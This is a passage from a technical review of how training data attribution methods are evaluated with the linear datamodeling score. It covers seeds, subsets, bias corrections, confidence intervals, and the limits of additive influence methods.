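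The formula also gives a rough estimate of each method's stability. Bae and colleagues' FashionMNIST scores for one and ten models imply a c of about 1.6 for influence functions and 0.4 for SOURCE. At those values, an infinitely large ensemble would score about 0.48 with influence functions and 0.54 with SOURCE, so randomness in the scores doesn't explain all of SOURCE's advantage.

Training ten or more models to calculate attribution scores takes a lot of compute. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, tested two ways to build an ensemble with less compute. One applies different random dropout masks to a trained model. With TRAK, masked versions of 5 models gave a higher LDS than 25 independently trained models on handwritten digits and pictures of cats and dogs. For a model that generates music, masked versions of a single model did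 better than 10 independent models.

The other approach uses LoRA, which freezes a model and trains a small set of additional parameters. For the music model, one base model with three LoRA versions scored about as high as five independent models and took 78% less training time. Deng and colleagues retrained only one model for each of the 50 test subsets, so the noise from a single seed lowers their LDS values by the full amount. This affects both kinds of ensemble equally, so the comparisons are still informative.

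The forecasting formula assumes independent members, so it may not work for these low-compute ensembles. Dropout versions of the same model share its initialization and training history, and averaging them can't remove the noise they share. An evaluator who estimated c from their differences would miss this noise and could underestimate the improvement from adding an independently trained model.

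### Predicting a single training run

Another way to handle training noise is to fix the seed. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) propose predicting how one particular model would have turned out if its training data had been different. They keep the initialization, data order and all other random choices the same in every retraining, so the output depends only on the data. λ is then zero and the noise ceiling is 1, even with one retrained model per subset.

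Their attribution method, also called MAGIC, gives each training example a weight w, which is 1 if the example is included and 0 if not. With everything else fixed, the query's output is a function f of the n weights. MAGIC calculates the gradient of f at the point where all weights are 1, and predicts the output for other weights with a linear approximation:

f(w) ≈ f(1) + ∇f(1) · (w − 1).

The calculation starts with the query's output and works backwards through every step of training, adding up how each example's weight affected each step. MAGIC computes this gradient exactly, while influence functions such as EK-FAC approximate it. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that a single gradient per query is enough to predict the output for every possible subset.

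Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random parts of the training data and using MAGIC to predict the resulting loss on each query. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also close to the actual losses in absolute terms, which the LDS doesn't measure.

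In the replication of the GPT-2 experiment by Quirke and colleagues, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.983, compared with 0.387 for SOURCE, 0.257 for EK-FAC and 0.184 for TrackStar, an influence-function method that compresses gradients to handle large datasets. Their training code leaves out an example by setting its loss weight to zero, so the other examples stay in the same batches and order. Deleting the example instead could move later examples into different batches, which would change the run in ways unrelated to the example's content.

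Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee that the output is predictable. If training is very sensitive to small changes, removing one example can change the output as much and as erratically as changing the seed. MAGIC therefore needs training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the gradient of f. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom had to adjust theirs, for example by adding a small constant to a square root in the Adam optimizer. Another solution is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but then the attribution scores don't cover the data used in those steps.

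MAGIC might not score 0.96 in a standard LDS evaluation. One reason is that Ilyas and Engstrom removed only 1% of the data (α = 0.99), while the standard evaluation removes 50%. The linear approximation works best for small changes, and MAGIC's LDS was noticeably lower when they removed 20%.

The more important reason is that the two evaluations have different targets. The standard LDS tests predictions of the average output over new training runs, and no method could reach 0.96 on that target at α = 0.99 with a few seeds. If influences are fixed and the noise is the same as at α = 0.5, Vary and colleagues' figure for CIFAR-10 implies that λ would be about 87, limiting the score to 0.11 with one seed and 0.23 with five.

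The low scores of the other methods also don't show that they predict average effects poorly. Removing an image may raise the loss in one run and lower it in another, depending on when the image appeared in training, so a method that perfectly predicted the average effect could still get a low score in the fixed-seed test. Conversely, MAGIC gets credit for predicting effects that might disappear with a different seed. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which also resumes training with the same data order for its tests, warns that its scores describe only the run they come from and that the ranking of blocks of data may change with another seed.

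The choice of target depends on what the user wants to know. To find out why a model already in use makes a particular mistake, it makes sense to study the training run that produced that model. Someone choosing data for the next model needs the average effect, since the next run will have a different seed.

Ilyas and Engstrom argue that predicting a single run is harder than predicting the average over runs. If a method could predict the run for any seed perfectly, averaging its predictions over many seeds would give the expected output, whereas a method that predicts the average perfectly may still fail on a single run. This is correct in principle, but their experiments only test the fixed-seed version, and good predictions for small removals don't ensure good predictions for half-size subsets.

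Averaging would also take a lot of compute. MAGIC needs a separate gradient for each query, and each gradient takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. This is less than TRAK or EK-FAC needs for one query, but averaging over ten seeds for the 2,000 queries of a standard evaluation would take as much compute as 60,000 to 100,000 training runs. Testing the result takes 500 runs on half the data.

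## How many subsets, seeds and queries to use

An LDS evaluation with M subsets and R seeds per subset takes N = MR training runs. With the usual 500 runs, an evaluation could use 100 subsets with five seeds each, 250 with two, or 500 with one. More seeds reduce training noise, while more subsets reduce the error from sampling only a few of the possible subsets. Adding queries requires no extra training runs, but it can't fully make up for having too few subsets.

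### Random error

The score varies with the subsets drawn. If the predictions for a single query are unrelated to the model outputs, their Spearman correlation over M subsets has a standard deviation of 1/√(M−1), which is 0.33 with 10 subsets, 0.10 with 100 and 0.05 with 400. The standard deviation is a little smaller if the predictions and outputs are related. For normally distributed data with a Pearson correlation of 0.5, it is about 0.08 with 100 subsets.

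The LDS of a single query is therefore imprecise even in a standard evaluation. If the true value is 0.3, a result of 0.15 or 0.45 would not be surprising. A list of the queries for which a method works best will include some that scored high by chance, because of which subsets were drawn.

### Why few subsets make the score too low

The Spearman correlation in a small sample is also too close to zero on average. The size of this bias depends on Kendall's correlation, τ, another measure of how well two lists agree in their order. A pair of subsets agrees if the subset with the higher prediction also has the higher output, and τ is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total number of pairs.

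The bias comes from the way ranks work. A subset's rank is 1 plus the number of other subsets below it. Multiplying its two ranks therefore counts the ways to choose a subset j with a lower prediction and a subset k with a lower output. If j and k are different subsets, the probability that both conditions hold is (ρ + 3)/12, where ρ is the true Spearman correlation. If they are the same subset, the probability is (1 + τ)/4. There are (M−1)(M−2) choices with different subsets and M−1 with the same one, so Kendall's correlation has a noticeable effect on the result only when M is small. Working this through gives an average sample correlation of

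((M−2)ρ + 3τ) / (M+1),

which differs from ρ by 3(τ−ρ)/(M+1). The table shows what this means for normally distributed data with a Pearson correlation of 0.5, where ρ is 0.48 and τ is 0.33. The last column gives the random error for one unrelated query.

| Subsets | Bias | Average score | Random error, one query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.090 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| 10 | −0.041 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 32 | −0.014 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
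| 100 | −0.004 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

For weak correlations in normal data, τ is about two-thirds of ρ, so the average score with M subsets is about M/(M+1) times the true score. It is 9% too low with 10 subsets and 1% too low with 100. Since this factor is nearly the same for every method, the bias rarely changes their ranking. It matters mainly when an evaluator wants the score's actual value or compares evaluations that use different numbers of subsets.

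### Removing the bias

Vary and colleagues correct the score with a formula that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948. If ρ̂ and τ̂ are the Spearman and Kendall correlations in the sample, then

((M+1)ρ̂ − 3τ̂) / (M−2)

is an unbiased estimate of the true Spearman correlation. It needs at least three subsets and assumes that there are no ties.

In the worked example with five subsets, the Spearman correlation was 0.9. One of the ten pairs was in the wrong order, so Kendall's correlation is (9−1)/10 = 0.8. The corrected score is (6 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.8)/3 = 1.0, which is a perfect score even though the method put two subsets in the wrong order.

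Rewriting the formula in terms of groups of three subsets explains this odd result. Each group counts as +1 if at most one of its three pairs is in the wrong order, and as −1 otherwise. The corrected score is the average over all groups. In the example, no group has more than one pair in the wrong order, so all ten count as +1.

An unbiased estimate is right on average over many evaluations, but any single estimate may be far off. With five subsets and an unrelated query, the correction raises the standard deviation from 0.50 to 0.61. With 100 subsets, the increase is only about 1%, so there is little reason to avoid the correction.

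### Tests with a bank of 300 subsets

Vary and colleagues tested the correction on the CIFAR-10 networks they also used to measure training noise. They averaged the outputs over all 40 seeds per subset, which removed most of the noise, and used one fixed set of predictions from 100 averaged TRAK models. They drew between 4 and 128 of the 300 subsets at random, 2,500 times for each number, and calculated the LDS over 2,000 queries. They used the ordinary LDS for all 300 subsets as the reference.

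With four subsets, the corrected score's root-mean-square error over the draws was 3.2% of the reference. An ordinary score from four subsets would be about 20% too low, based on the M/(M+1) approximation. With 32 subsets, the corrected score was as accurate as the ordinary score with 96. Vary and colleagues found similar gains for EK-FAC and SOURCE, and on MNIST, when they averaged five seeds instead of 40.

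Four training runs are still not enough for an evaluation, because each four-subset estimate used 40 seeds per subset, or 160 trained networks. The test also measures only the distance from the 300-subset reference, which is itself an estimate of the LDS over all possible subsets and has some random error.

The reference was an ordinary score, which has a small bias, so Vary and colleagues adjusted the formula to estimate that biased value. The same adjustment helps compare a small evaluation with published results. If u is the corrected score from a few subsets, then ((P−2)u + 3τ̂)/(P+1) estimates the ordinary score with P subsets.

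### Adding queries

All queries share the same subsets and retrained models, so their errors are not independent. If those subsets and models happen to favor a method on one photograph of a cat, they will probably favor it on similar photographs too. Averaging over 2,000 queries therefore probably won't reduce an error of 0.10 to about 0.002, as it would if the errors were independent.

Let v be the variance of the error for one query and r the average correlation between the errors for two queries. The variance of the average over Q queries is

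v(r + (1−r)/Q).

As Q increases, this approaches vr, not zero. For a method with no predictive power, the correlation between two queries' errors is roughly the correlation between their predictions times the correlation between their outputs. Extra queries therefore help least when a method gives every query similar scores.

Zheng and colleagues report larger uncertainties than would be expected if errors were independent across queries. They used 64 subsets, which implies an error of about 0.126 for one unrelated query, or 0.004 for the average over 1,000 independent queries. For generated ArtBench-2 images, the standard deviation was 0.0064 for D-TRAK with 100 timesteps, and 0.0145 for a baseline that scores training images by their CLIP similarity to the query. An average correlation of only 0.012 between queries' errors would explain the second figure. In that case, going from 1,000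 to 10,000 queries would reduce the error from 0.0145 to 0.0140, while doubling the subsets would reduce it to about 0.010.

The finite-subset bias has the same sign for almost every query, so averaging over more queries doesn't reduce it. With 32 subsets and the correlation in the table above, the bias of −0.014 is small compared with the random error for one query, but it can easily exceed the random error after averaging over a thousand queries. When Vary and colleagues repeated their analysis with 1, 100 and 1,000 queries, the variance fell as the number of queries grew, but the bias remained and became the main source of error.

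Using very few queries causes a different problem, because a method may work better on some queries than on others. If the true LDS has a standard deviation of 0.15 across queries, choosing 50 at random adds an error of about 0.02 to the average, compared with 0.003 for 2,000. This is a reason to use at least several hundred queries when each takes little compute. Some attribution methods need a long calculation for each query, so Park and colleagues computed one version of influence functions for only 50 to 100 validation examples.

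### Confidence intervals

The usual way to calculate a confidence interval for the LDS is to bootstrap over subsets:

1. Draw M subsets from the M in the evaluation, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each query, calculate the Spearman correlation over the drawn subsets, and average over queries.
3. Repeat this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval, and their standard deviation estimates the standard error.

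The same resampled subsets must be used for all queries to preserve the correlation between their errors. Resampling queries instead of subsets would treat the retrained models as fixed and could give a confidence interval that is much too narrow. Resampling both would also account for the choice of queries.

Park et al. and Bae et al. report 95% intervals from resampling subsets. Zheng et al. resample the same way but report one standard deviation, so their "±" value is about half what it would be for a 95% interval.

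These intervals leave out the randomness in the attribution scores, since every resample uses the same scores. They also don't correct for the attenuation caused by training noise, so a narrow interval may surround a value far below the noise-free LDS. Sharing seeds across subsets can also make the intervals too narrow.

The bootstrap works poorly with the correction for finite-subset bias because it can draw the same subset more than once, which creates ties. A jackknife avoids this by leaving subsets out instead of repeating them. To estimate the uncertainty of a related quantity, Vary and colleagues divided the subsets at random into 20 groups and repeated the calculation 20 times, leaving out a different group each time. The standard error is the standard deviation of the 20 results (with divisor 20) multiplied by √19, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of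 the estimate.

### Comparing two methods on the same subsets

An evaluator comparing two methods should calculate an interval for the difference between their scores. For each bootstrap draw, the evaluator computes both LDS values from the same subsets and subtracts one from the other. Unusually noisy outputs in a draw tend to lower both scores, so much of the error cancels.

Suppose two methods have scores of 0.300 and 0.315, each with a standard error of 0.010. Their 95% intervals overlap, which might suggest that the difference is due to chance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is

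√(0.010² + 0.010² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.010²) = 0.0063,

and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.003 to 0.027. Had the two methods been tested on separate sets of retrained models, the standard error would have been 0.014, and the interval would have included zero.

The more similar the methods' predictions are, the more their errors cancel, so pairing helps most when comparing versions of one method, such as TRAK with two settings. It may help little when comparing a gradient method with one that uses image similarity. Both methods also need to be scored on the same queries, or the difference will partly reflect which queries are easier to predict.

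A small first evaluation can show how many subsets a comparison needs. Suppose 50 subsets give a standard error of 0.012 for the difference, and the evaluator wants a 95% interval of ±0.01. The standard error then has to fall to 0.0051. Because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of subsets, the evaluator needs about 50 × (0.012/0.0051)² ≈ 280 subsets. Setting that number in advance is better than adding subsets until the difference looks significant, because repeated checking makes a false positive more likely.

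### More subsets or more seeds

With a fixed number of training runs, more seeds means fewer subsets. The table shows the trade-off for one query with 500 runs, a noise-free Pearson correlation of 0.6 and the noise-to-signal ratio (λ = 3.43) that Vary and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. The figures are approximate. They assume normally distributed data and leave out the finite-subset bias.

| Subsets × seeds | Average score | Bias from training noise | Random error | Total error |
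|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 × 1 | 0.29 | −0.31 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 100 × 5 | 0.46 | −0.14 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 25 × 20 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 10 × 50 | 0.58 | −0.02 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 250 × 2, noise-corrected | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Averaging over many queries shrinks the random error but not the bias from training noise. With many queries and no correction for that bias, more seeds are therefore better. This supports Bae and colleagues' decision to use as many seeds as they could.

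Vary and colleagues describe the trade-off in general terms. For plain averaging over seeds, the error is at most of the order of

√(R/N) + λ/R.

The first term is the random error, which depends on the number of subsets, N/R. The second is the bias from training noise. Increasing the number of seeds, R, raises the first term and lowers the second, and the two are equal when R = λ^(2/3) N^(1/3). The error is then proportional to N^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many training runs. The best number of seeds doubles when the number of training runs grows eightfold, so if an evaluator always uses five seeds, the error will eventually stop falling.

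Subtracting the estimated noise variance removes the need to keep adding seeds. With any fixed number of seeds from two upwards, the error then shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2), and halving it takes four times as many runs. For a tenfold reduction, the difference is between 1,000 times as many runs and 100 times as many. (These are theoretical rates for large budgets, and they give no exact error for a particular evaluation.)

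An evaluator who only wants to rank methods has less reason to train several models per subset. For a single query, training noise shrinks the difference between two methods by a factor of √(1 + λ/R), while the random error grows with √R when the budget is fixed. For weak correlations, the difference divided by its random error is therefore proportional to

√(N/(R + λ)),

which is highest with one seed. At the CIFAR-10 noise level, 500 subsets with one seed would make this ratio about 38% higher than 100 subsets with five seeds. At the lower level measured for BERT on QNLI (λ = 0.19), it would be about twice as high. The disadvantage of a single seed is that it rules out the noise correction, so noisy queries count for less in the average, which can affect the ranking.

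Vary and colleagues correct for training noise and finite-subset bias together by first converting the unbiased Spearman score, averaged over queries, to a Pearson correlation. They multiply this by the ratio of the noise-corrected Pearson score to the ordinary one, then convert the result back to a Spearman score. For example, an unbiased Spearman score of 0.44 converts to a Pearson correlation of 0.457. If the noise correction raises the Pearson score by 30%, multiplying by 1.3 gives 0.594, which converts back to a Spearman score of 0.58. The combined correction isn't guaranteed to be exactly unbiased, because the conversions aren't linear.

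### What published evaluations use

Published evaluations vary widely in size. At the small extreme, *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents an attribution library with benchmarks that use 50 models per LDS, each trained on a random half of the data. At the large extreme, *DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that slightly perturbs a model many times and scores each training example by how its loss varies together with the query's loss, and tests it with 2,000 subsets of CIFAR-10.

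| Evaluation | Subsets (M) | Seeds (R) | Subset fraction (α) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 2,000 |
| Bae and colleagues | 100 | 5 to 100 | mostly 0.5 | up to 2,000 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 64 | 3 | 0.5 | 1,000 held-out, 1,000 generated |
| Deng and colleagues, *dattri* | 50 | 1 | 0.5 | 178 to 500 |
| Pan and colleagues | 2,000 | – | 0.5 | 10,000 |
| Quirke and colleagues | 400 models in total | – | – | 50 |
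| Liu and colleagues, *RL-IF* | 100 | 32 | 4,096 samples removed | a validation loss |
| Vary and colleagues | 300 or 400 | 40 or 20 | 0.5 | 481 or 2,000 |

The total number of training runs ranges from 50 in *dattri* to 12,000 for Vary and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. The range is partly due to model size, since larger models take more compute to retrain.

A score computed from many subsets can still be inaccurate. Pan and colleagues use 2,000 subsets, which leaves a random error of only about 0.02 for one query and almost no finite-subset bias. But they don't give the number of seeds in their description of the evaluation. If they trained one model per subset and their networks were as noisy as those of Vary and colleagues, even a perfect method would score less than 0.5.

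The 50 models in *dattri* give a random error of 0.14 for one query and a finite-subset bias of about 2%. Deng and colleagues keep them separate from another 50 that attribution methods can use for ensembles. The library provides the trained models, so researchers can test a new method without retraining. Vary and colleagues have also published the outputs of all their retrained models. Researchers can use these outputs to calculate an LDS from hundreds of subsets on CIFAR-10, QNLI or WikiText-2, as long as their attribution scores refer to the same training examples and training procedure.

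### Suggested allocations

With about 100 training runs, 50 subsets with two seeds each is a sensible choice because it lets the evaluator correct for both training noise and finite-subset bias. The evaluator should also use several hundred queries or more if the attribution method allows it. The score will be accurate enough to separate a good method from a poor one, but detecting differences of a few hundredths may need more subsets. If only the ranking of methods matters, 100 subsets with one seed each will detect differences slightly better when training noise is high and clearly better when it is low.

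If about 1,000 runs are available, a pilot of 20 subsets with five seeds each is worth running first to estimate λ. The pilot takes 100 runs, and the remaining 900 can cover another 450 subsets with two seeds each or another 180 with five. The pilot models count towards the final evaluation in both cases.

Whether two or five seeds is better depends on the noise. The calculations below assume a fixed number of runs and normally distributed data with a noise-free Pearson correlation of 0.6. At λ = 0.19, the random error of the noise-corrected score is about 50% larger with five seeds than with two, so two is better. At λ = 3.43, the errors are almost equal, but five seeds are more convenient because the same models also give an ordinary five-seed score to compare with published results. At λ = 10, the error is about 40% larger with two seeds than with five, and using more than five reduces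 it little further.

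## What the score assumes about adding up individual influences

An attribution method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. If two training images have scores of 2 and 3 for a query, including both raises the prediction by 5, whatever else the subset contains. The LDS therefore tests both the individual scores and the assumption that individual effects are additive. If they aren't, the best possible scores may still have an LDS below 1, even without training noise.

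### Additive by construction or by convention

Park and colleagues describe linearity as a hidden assumption of most of the methods they compare. Linear datamodels are additive because each one is a weighted sum.

Adding up influence-function scores is a convention. The sum of several examples' influences is a first-order approximation to the effect of changing all their weights together, and it leaves out how one example affects another's influence. TracIn implicitly makes the same assumption. One could instead recompute the influences after each removal, but each score would then depend on which other examples were present, so no single list of scores would be enough.

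Park and colleagues also count Shapley values as additive by construction, but that additivity is guaranteed only for the full training set. The values of all the training examples add up to the difference between the output with all the data and the output with none, but the values of the examples in a smaller subset needn't add up to that subset's output.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* gives an example with four groups of training data. The model succeeds (output 1) if the training subset contains group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4, and otherwise fails (output 0). By symmetry, each group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so adding the values predicts 1/2 for any pair of groups. But the model succeeds with four of the six pairs and fails with the other two. The LDS over these pairs is undefined because all the predictions are equal, even though the Shapley values are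 correct.

No other scores would do better in this example. The two groups left out of a pair always have the same output as the pair, but their scores have a low sum whenever the pair's scores have a high sum. The correlation is therefore zero for any set of scores, unless every pair has the same sum, in which case it is undefined.

### The limit on any additive method

An additive function assigns a fixed number to each training example and predicts a subset's output as a constant plus the numbers of the examples in it. Let A be the additive function that comes closest to the expected output F, measured by the average squared error over random subsets. Then

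F(S) = A(S) + I(S),

where I contains the interactions, the part of the output that no additive function can explain. Let L be the share of the variance that A does explain:

L = variance of A / variance of F.

I is uncorrelated with every additive function. If it were correlated with one, adding a small multiple of that function to A would reduce the squared error, so A would not have been the best fit. An additive method's predictions g therefore have the same covariance with F as with A. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

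Pearson(g, F) = √L × Pearson(g, A).

The last factor is at most 1, so no additive method can have a Pearson correlation above √L with the expected outputs. If sums explain half the variance, the limit is 0.71.

The formula also gives a lower bound on L. If an additive method has a noise-free correlation of 0.65 for a query, then L is at least 0.65² = 0.42 for that query. A low correlation does not imply that L is low, because the method's scores may be bad.

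The limit applies to Pearson correlations, and a Spearman correlation can exceed it. Suppose the output doubles with every helpful example in the subset. A sum that counts the helpful examples then puts every subset in the right order, so its Spearman correlation with the output is 1, but its Pearson correlation is below 1 because the output doesn't rise linearly with the count. Interactions still lower the Spearman correlation when they change the order of the subsets, as in the example with four groups.

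Training noise lowers the correlation further, by the same factor as for any other method. With a noise-to-signal ratio λ and R seeds per subset, the highest possible Pearson correlation for an additive method is

√L / √(1 + λ/R).

Correcting a score for noise removes only the second factor. A perfect additive method would have a noise-corrected score of about √L, not 1.

### Duplicates in the training data

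Suppose the training set contains k copies of the same image, and any one of them is enough to raise the query's output from 0 to 1. Nothing else affects the output. Each copy is in the subset with probability 1/2, independently of the others. (LDS subsets have a fixed size, but in a large training set the inclusion of one example has almost no effect on the chance of including another.)

The output is 0 only if all k copies are missing, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. Its variance is therefore 2⁻ᵏ(1 − 2⁻ᵏ).

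In the best additive function, the number for each copy is the average output with that copy minus the average output without it. With the copy, the output is always 1. Without it, the output is 1 unless the other k − 1 copies are missing too, so the average is 1 − 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. The difference is 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. Whether a copy is included has a variance of 1/4, so the k copies together give the additive function a variance of

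k × (2⁻⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)² × 1/4 = k × 2⁻²ᵏ.

Dividing this by the variance of the output gives

L = k / (2ᵏ − 1).

The last column of the table combines this limit with the noise that Vary and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, where the noise ceiling with five seeds is 0.77.

| Copies | Share explained by sums (L) | Limit without noise | Limit with CIFAR-10 noise, 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
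| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

With two copies, a correlation of 0.5 is about 80% of the highest value an additive method could reach, and with five copies no additive method could reach 0.5. An additive method predicts a higher output for a subset with four copies than for a subset with one, but the two outputs differ only by noise.

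Most queries depend on other examples as well. If a pair of duplicates accounts for half the variance and the rest comes from examples whose effects add up, L is 0.83 and the limit rises to 0.91.

The limit also depends on the subset fraction α. For two copies, L = 2(1 − α)/(2 − α), which gives limits of 0.97 at α = 0.1 and 0.43 at α = 0.9. Two copies rarely appear together in small subsets, so their effects nearly add up, whereas in large subsets one copy usually makes the other redundant. But at α = 0.9, the output changes only in the 1% of subsets that lack both copies. If the query also depends on other examples, the duplicates therefore add little to the variance and have less effect on the LDS.

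### Datamodels as the best additive predictor

A linear datamodel estimates A directly from retrained models. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) derives what the fit converges to when each example is included independently with the same probability. The best weight for an example is its empirical influence, the same difference in average outputs as in the duplicates example. The remaining squared error is the total variance of all interactions between two or more examples. With unlimited retraining, no other list of scores would predict the outputs with a smaller squared error, which is why Park and colleagues can treat datamodels as an "oracle".

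With limited retraining, datamodels can be far from this ideal. Suppose someone estimates each weight from m half-size subsets, with one model per subset, by subtracting the average output of the models trained without the example from the average of those trained with it. If σ is the standard deviation of the outputs, the standard error is 2σ/√m. For additive influences with a typical size of s, the variance formula for half-size subsets gives σ² = (1 + λ)ns²/4, so the standard error is

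s × √((1 + λ)n/m).

For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 and λ = 3.43, reducing the standard error to the size of a typical influence takes about 220,000 models. The predictions would correlate with A at about 0.15 with 5,000 models and about 0.76 with 300,000.

Ilyas and colleagues improved on this simple estimate with lasso regression, which penalizes large weights and sets many weights to zero. This helps if most training images hardly affect a given query. According to Saunshi and colleagues, the number of models that lasso needs grows with the number of nonzero weights and only with the logarithm of the number of training examples. When Ilyas and colleagues left out the penalty, a datamodel fitted on 300,000 networks had a larger error on new subsets than one fitted on 10,000 networks with the best penalty.

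TRAK outperformed datamodels in Park and colleagues' comparison. On CIFAR-10, datamodels fitted on 5,000 networks had an LDS of 0.199, compared with 0.271 for TRAK with 20 networks. On QNLI, datamodels fitted on 20,000 models scored 0.344, compared with 0.416 for TRAK with 10 models. A published datamodel's score is therefore not an upper limit for other methods. It may be low because the datamodel is badly estimated, even if a sum of individual influences could predict the outputs well.

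The strongest evidence that sums can predict neural networks' outputs is the correlation above 0.99 that Ilyas and colleagues found for their larger datamodels. This correlation pools many queries, so it doesn't imply that L is close to 1 for each of them. They also plotted three test images separately and found a strong linear relationship for each, but three images are too few to show what is typical.

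### Why sums might fit, and how to measure L

Retraining a neural network is complicated, so it is surprising that a sum of individual examples' influences can predict the result. Saunshi and colleagues offer an explanation based on noise stability, which measures how similar a function's values are for two overlapping inputs. Here the input is the training set, and networks trained on two large sets with many examples in common should behave similarly on a query. They use a theorem from harmonic analysis to show that an output with high noise stability must be close to an additive function.

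This explanation is incomplete. A constant also counts as an additive function in the theorem, so an output that barely changes between subsets easily satisfies it. The LDS depends on those small changes, which can consist mostly of interactions without violating the theorem.

The same idea is more useful as a way to measure L without fitting a datamodel. The evaluator draws a random subset, then makes a second one by keeping each example's status (in or out) with probability r and redrawing it otherwise. The covariance between the two subsets' expected outputs is

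V₁r + V₂r² + V₃r³ + …,

where V₁ is the variance of the additive part, V₂ the variance due to interactions between pairs, V₃ the variance due to interactions between triples, and so on. L is V₁ divided by the sum of all these terms. At r = 0.5, the correlation between the expected outputs would be 0.5 for a purely additive output and 0.25 for one that consisted only of pair interactions. For an output that depends on two duplicates, it would be 0.42.

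The evaluator can train models on such pairs of subsets at several values of r, then fit a curve to obtain V₁. The number of models needed depends on the desired precision but not on the size of the training set. The two models in a pair should have different seeds so that training noise doesn't add to the covariance. The total variance needs a separate correction for noise.

Saunshi and colleagues applied a version of this method to the margins of 1,000 test examples. For almost half of them, interactions made up less than 10% of the average squared output, which includes the square of the mean as well as the variance. If a query has a mean margin of 3 and a variance of 1, and half of the variance comes from interactions, the reported share is 0.5/10 = 5%. But L is only 0.5, so the limit for additive methods is 0.71.

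They also found that sums fit best when the networks were confidently right or wrong. The large squared mean in the denominator probably explains at least part of this pattern.

### Evidence of interactions

Early evidence was fairly favorable to estimating a group's effect by summing its members' influences. In 2019, Koh, Ang, Teo and Liang studied how removing groups of training examples affects linear models. According to Saunshi and colleagues, a group's effect was often well correlated with the sum of its members' influences. Basu, You and Feizi then developed a second-order version of influence functions for groups, which adds terms for pairs of examples. It predicted group effects better than the first-order version, so the sums had missed a predictable part of those effects.

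*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* measures how much predictive accuracy can be lost by adding up individual influences in a task with strong interactions. Small transformers learn to carry out three arithmetic steps in a row. A different pair of the eight training-data groups teaches each step, so the two groups in a pair are redundant, while groups for different steps are useful only together. The paper fits several kinds of datamodel to the results of training on 128 subsets, then uses them to predict the results for new subsets of four groups. It compares these direct predictions with sums of Shapley values calculated from the same datamodels.

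| Datamodel | Spearman, direct predictions | Spearman, summed Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| Pairwise interactions | 0.730 | 0.377 |
| Kernel (RBF) | 0.738 | 0.386 |
| Tensor train | 0.697 | 0.358 |

The kernel datamodel predicts similar outputs for similar subsets, and the tensor train represents interactions among many groups with relatively few parameters. Both lost about half their correlation when sums of individual scores replaced their direct predictions.

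Better individual scores probably could not have made up the difference. In an idealized version of the task, the model succeeds exactly when the subset covers all three steps. Six of the eight groups matter for a given query, and they all have the same role, so the best additive function counts how many of them are in the subset. For subsets of four groups, this count explains 2/7 of the variance, which limits the correlation to about 0.53.

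This task contains interactions by design, but the paper also includes a more ordinary example. A simple text classifier (naive Bayes) learns to sort news articles by topic from ten groups of articles, with two or three groups per topic. Fitted to half of the 1,024 possible subsets, the linear datamodel left 48% of the variance in the other half unexplained, while the best tensor datamodel left 1.4%. The linear datamodel has only 11 parameters, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain its error. L is therefore about 0.52, and the limit for additive methods is about 0.72. The linear datamodel probably fits poorly because the groups for one topic can partly replace each other, but the classifier does badly if all of them are missing.

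L can also change during training. In another arithmetic task, non-additive effects made up as much as 66% of the variance at one stage (a limit of 0.58) and about 22% at the end (a limit of 0.88). Two halves of the hardest training data reinforced each other while the model was learning to solve the hardest problems, but were redundant by the end.

All these experiments use eight to ten large groups, so the results may not apply to 50,000 individual images, most of which have only small effects on a query. MAGIC provides direct evidence that effects can be nearly additive in that case. Its predictions are sums of individual influences, and its LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 implies that they explained roughly 93% of the variance, although the seeds were fixed and only 1% of the data was removed.

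### A method that models pairs

Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, propose an attribution method that includes interactions between pairs of training documents. Each document has a relevance score for the target and a vector φᵢ that summarizes its effect on the model. The prediction for a subset combines the sum of the relevance scores with terms based on the squared length of the summed vectors:

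‖Σφᵢ‖² = Σ‖φᵢ‖² + 2 Σ φᵢ·φⱼ, where the last sum runs over pairs.

The theory behind GRASP subtracts this squared length as a penalty, which is larger when documents push the model in the same direction. For example, if a document has a relevance of 1 and a squared length of 0.2, m copies of it have a predicted value of m − 0.2m². The first copy adds 0.8, the second adds 0.4 and the third adds nothing. The formula therefore accounts for diminishing returns, but a fourth copy would lower the predicted value by 0.4, whereas the value of real duplicates would level off.

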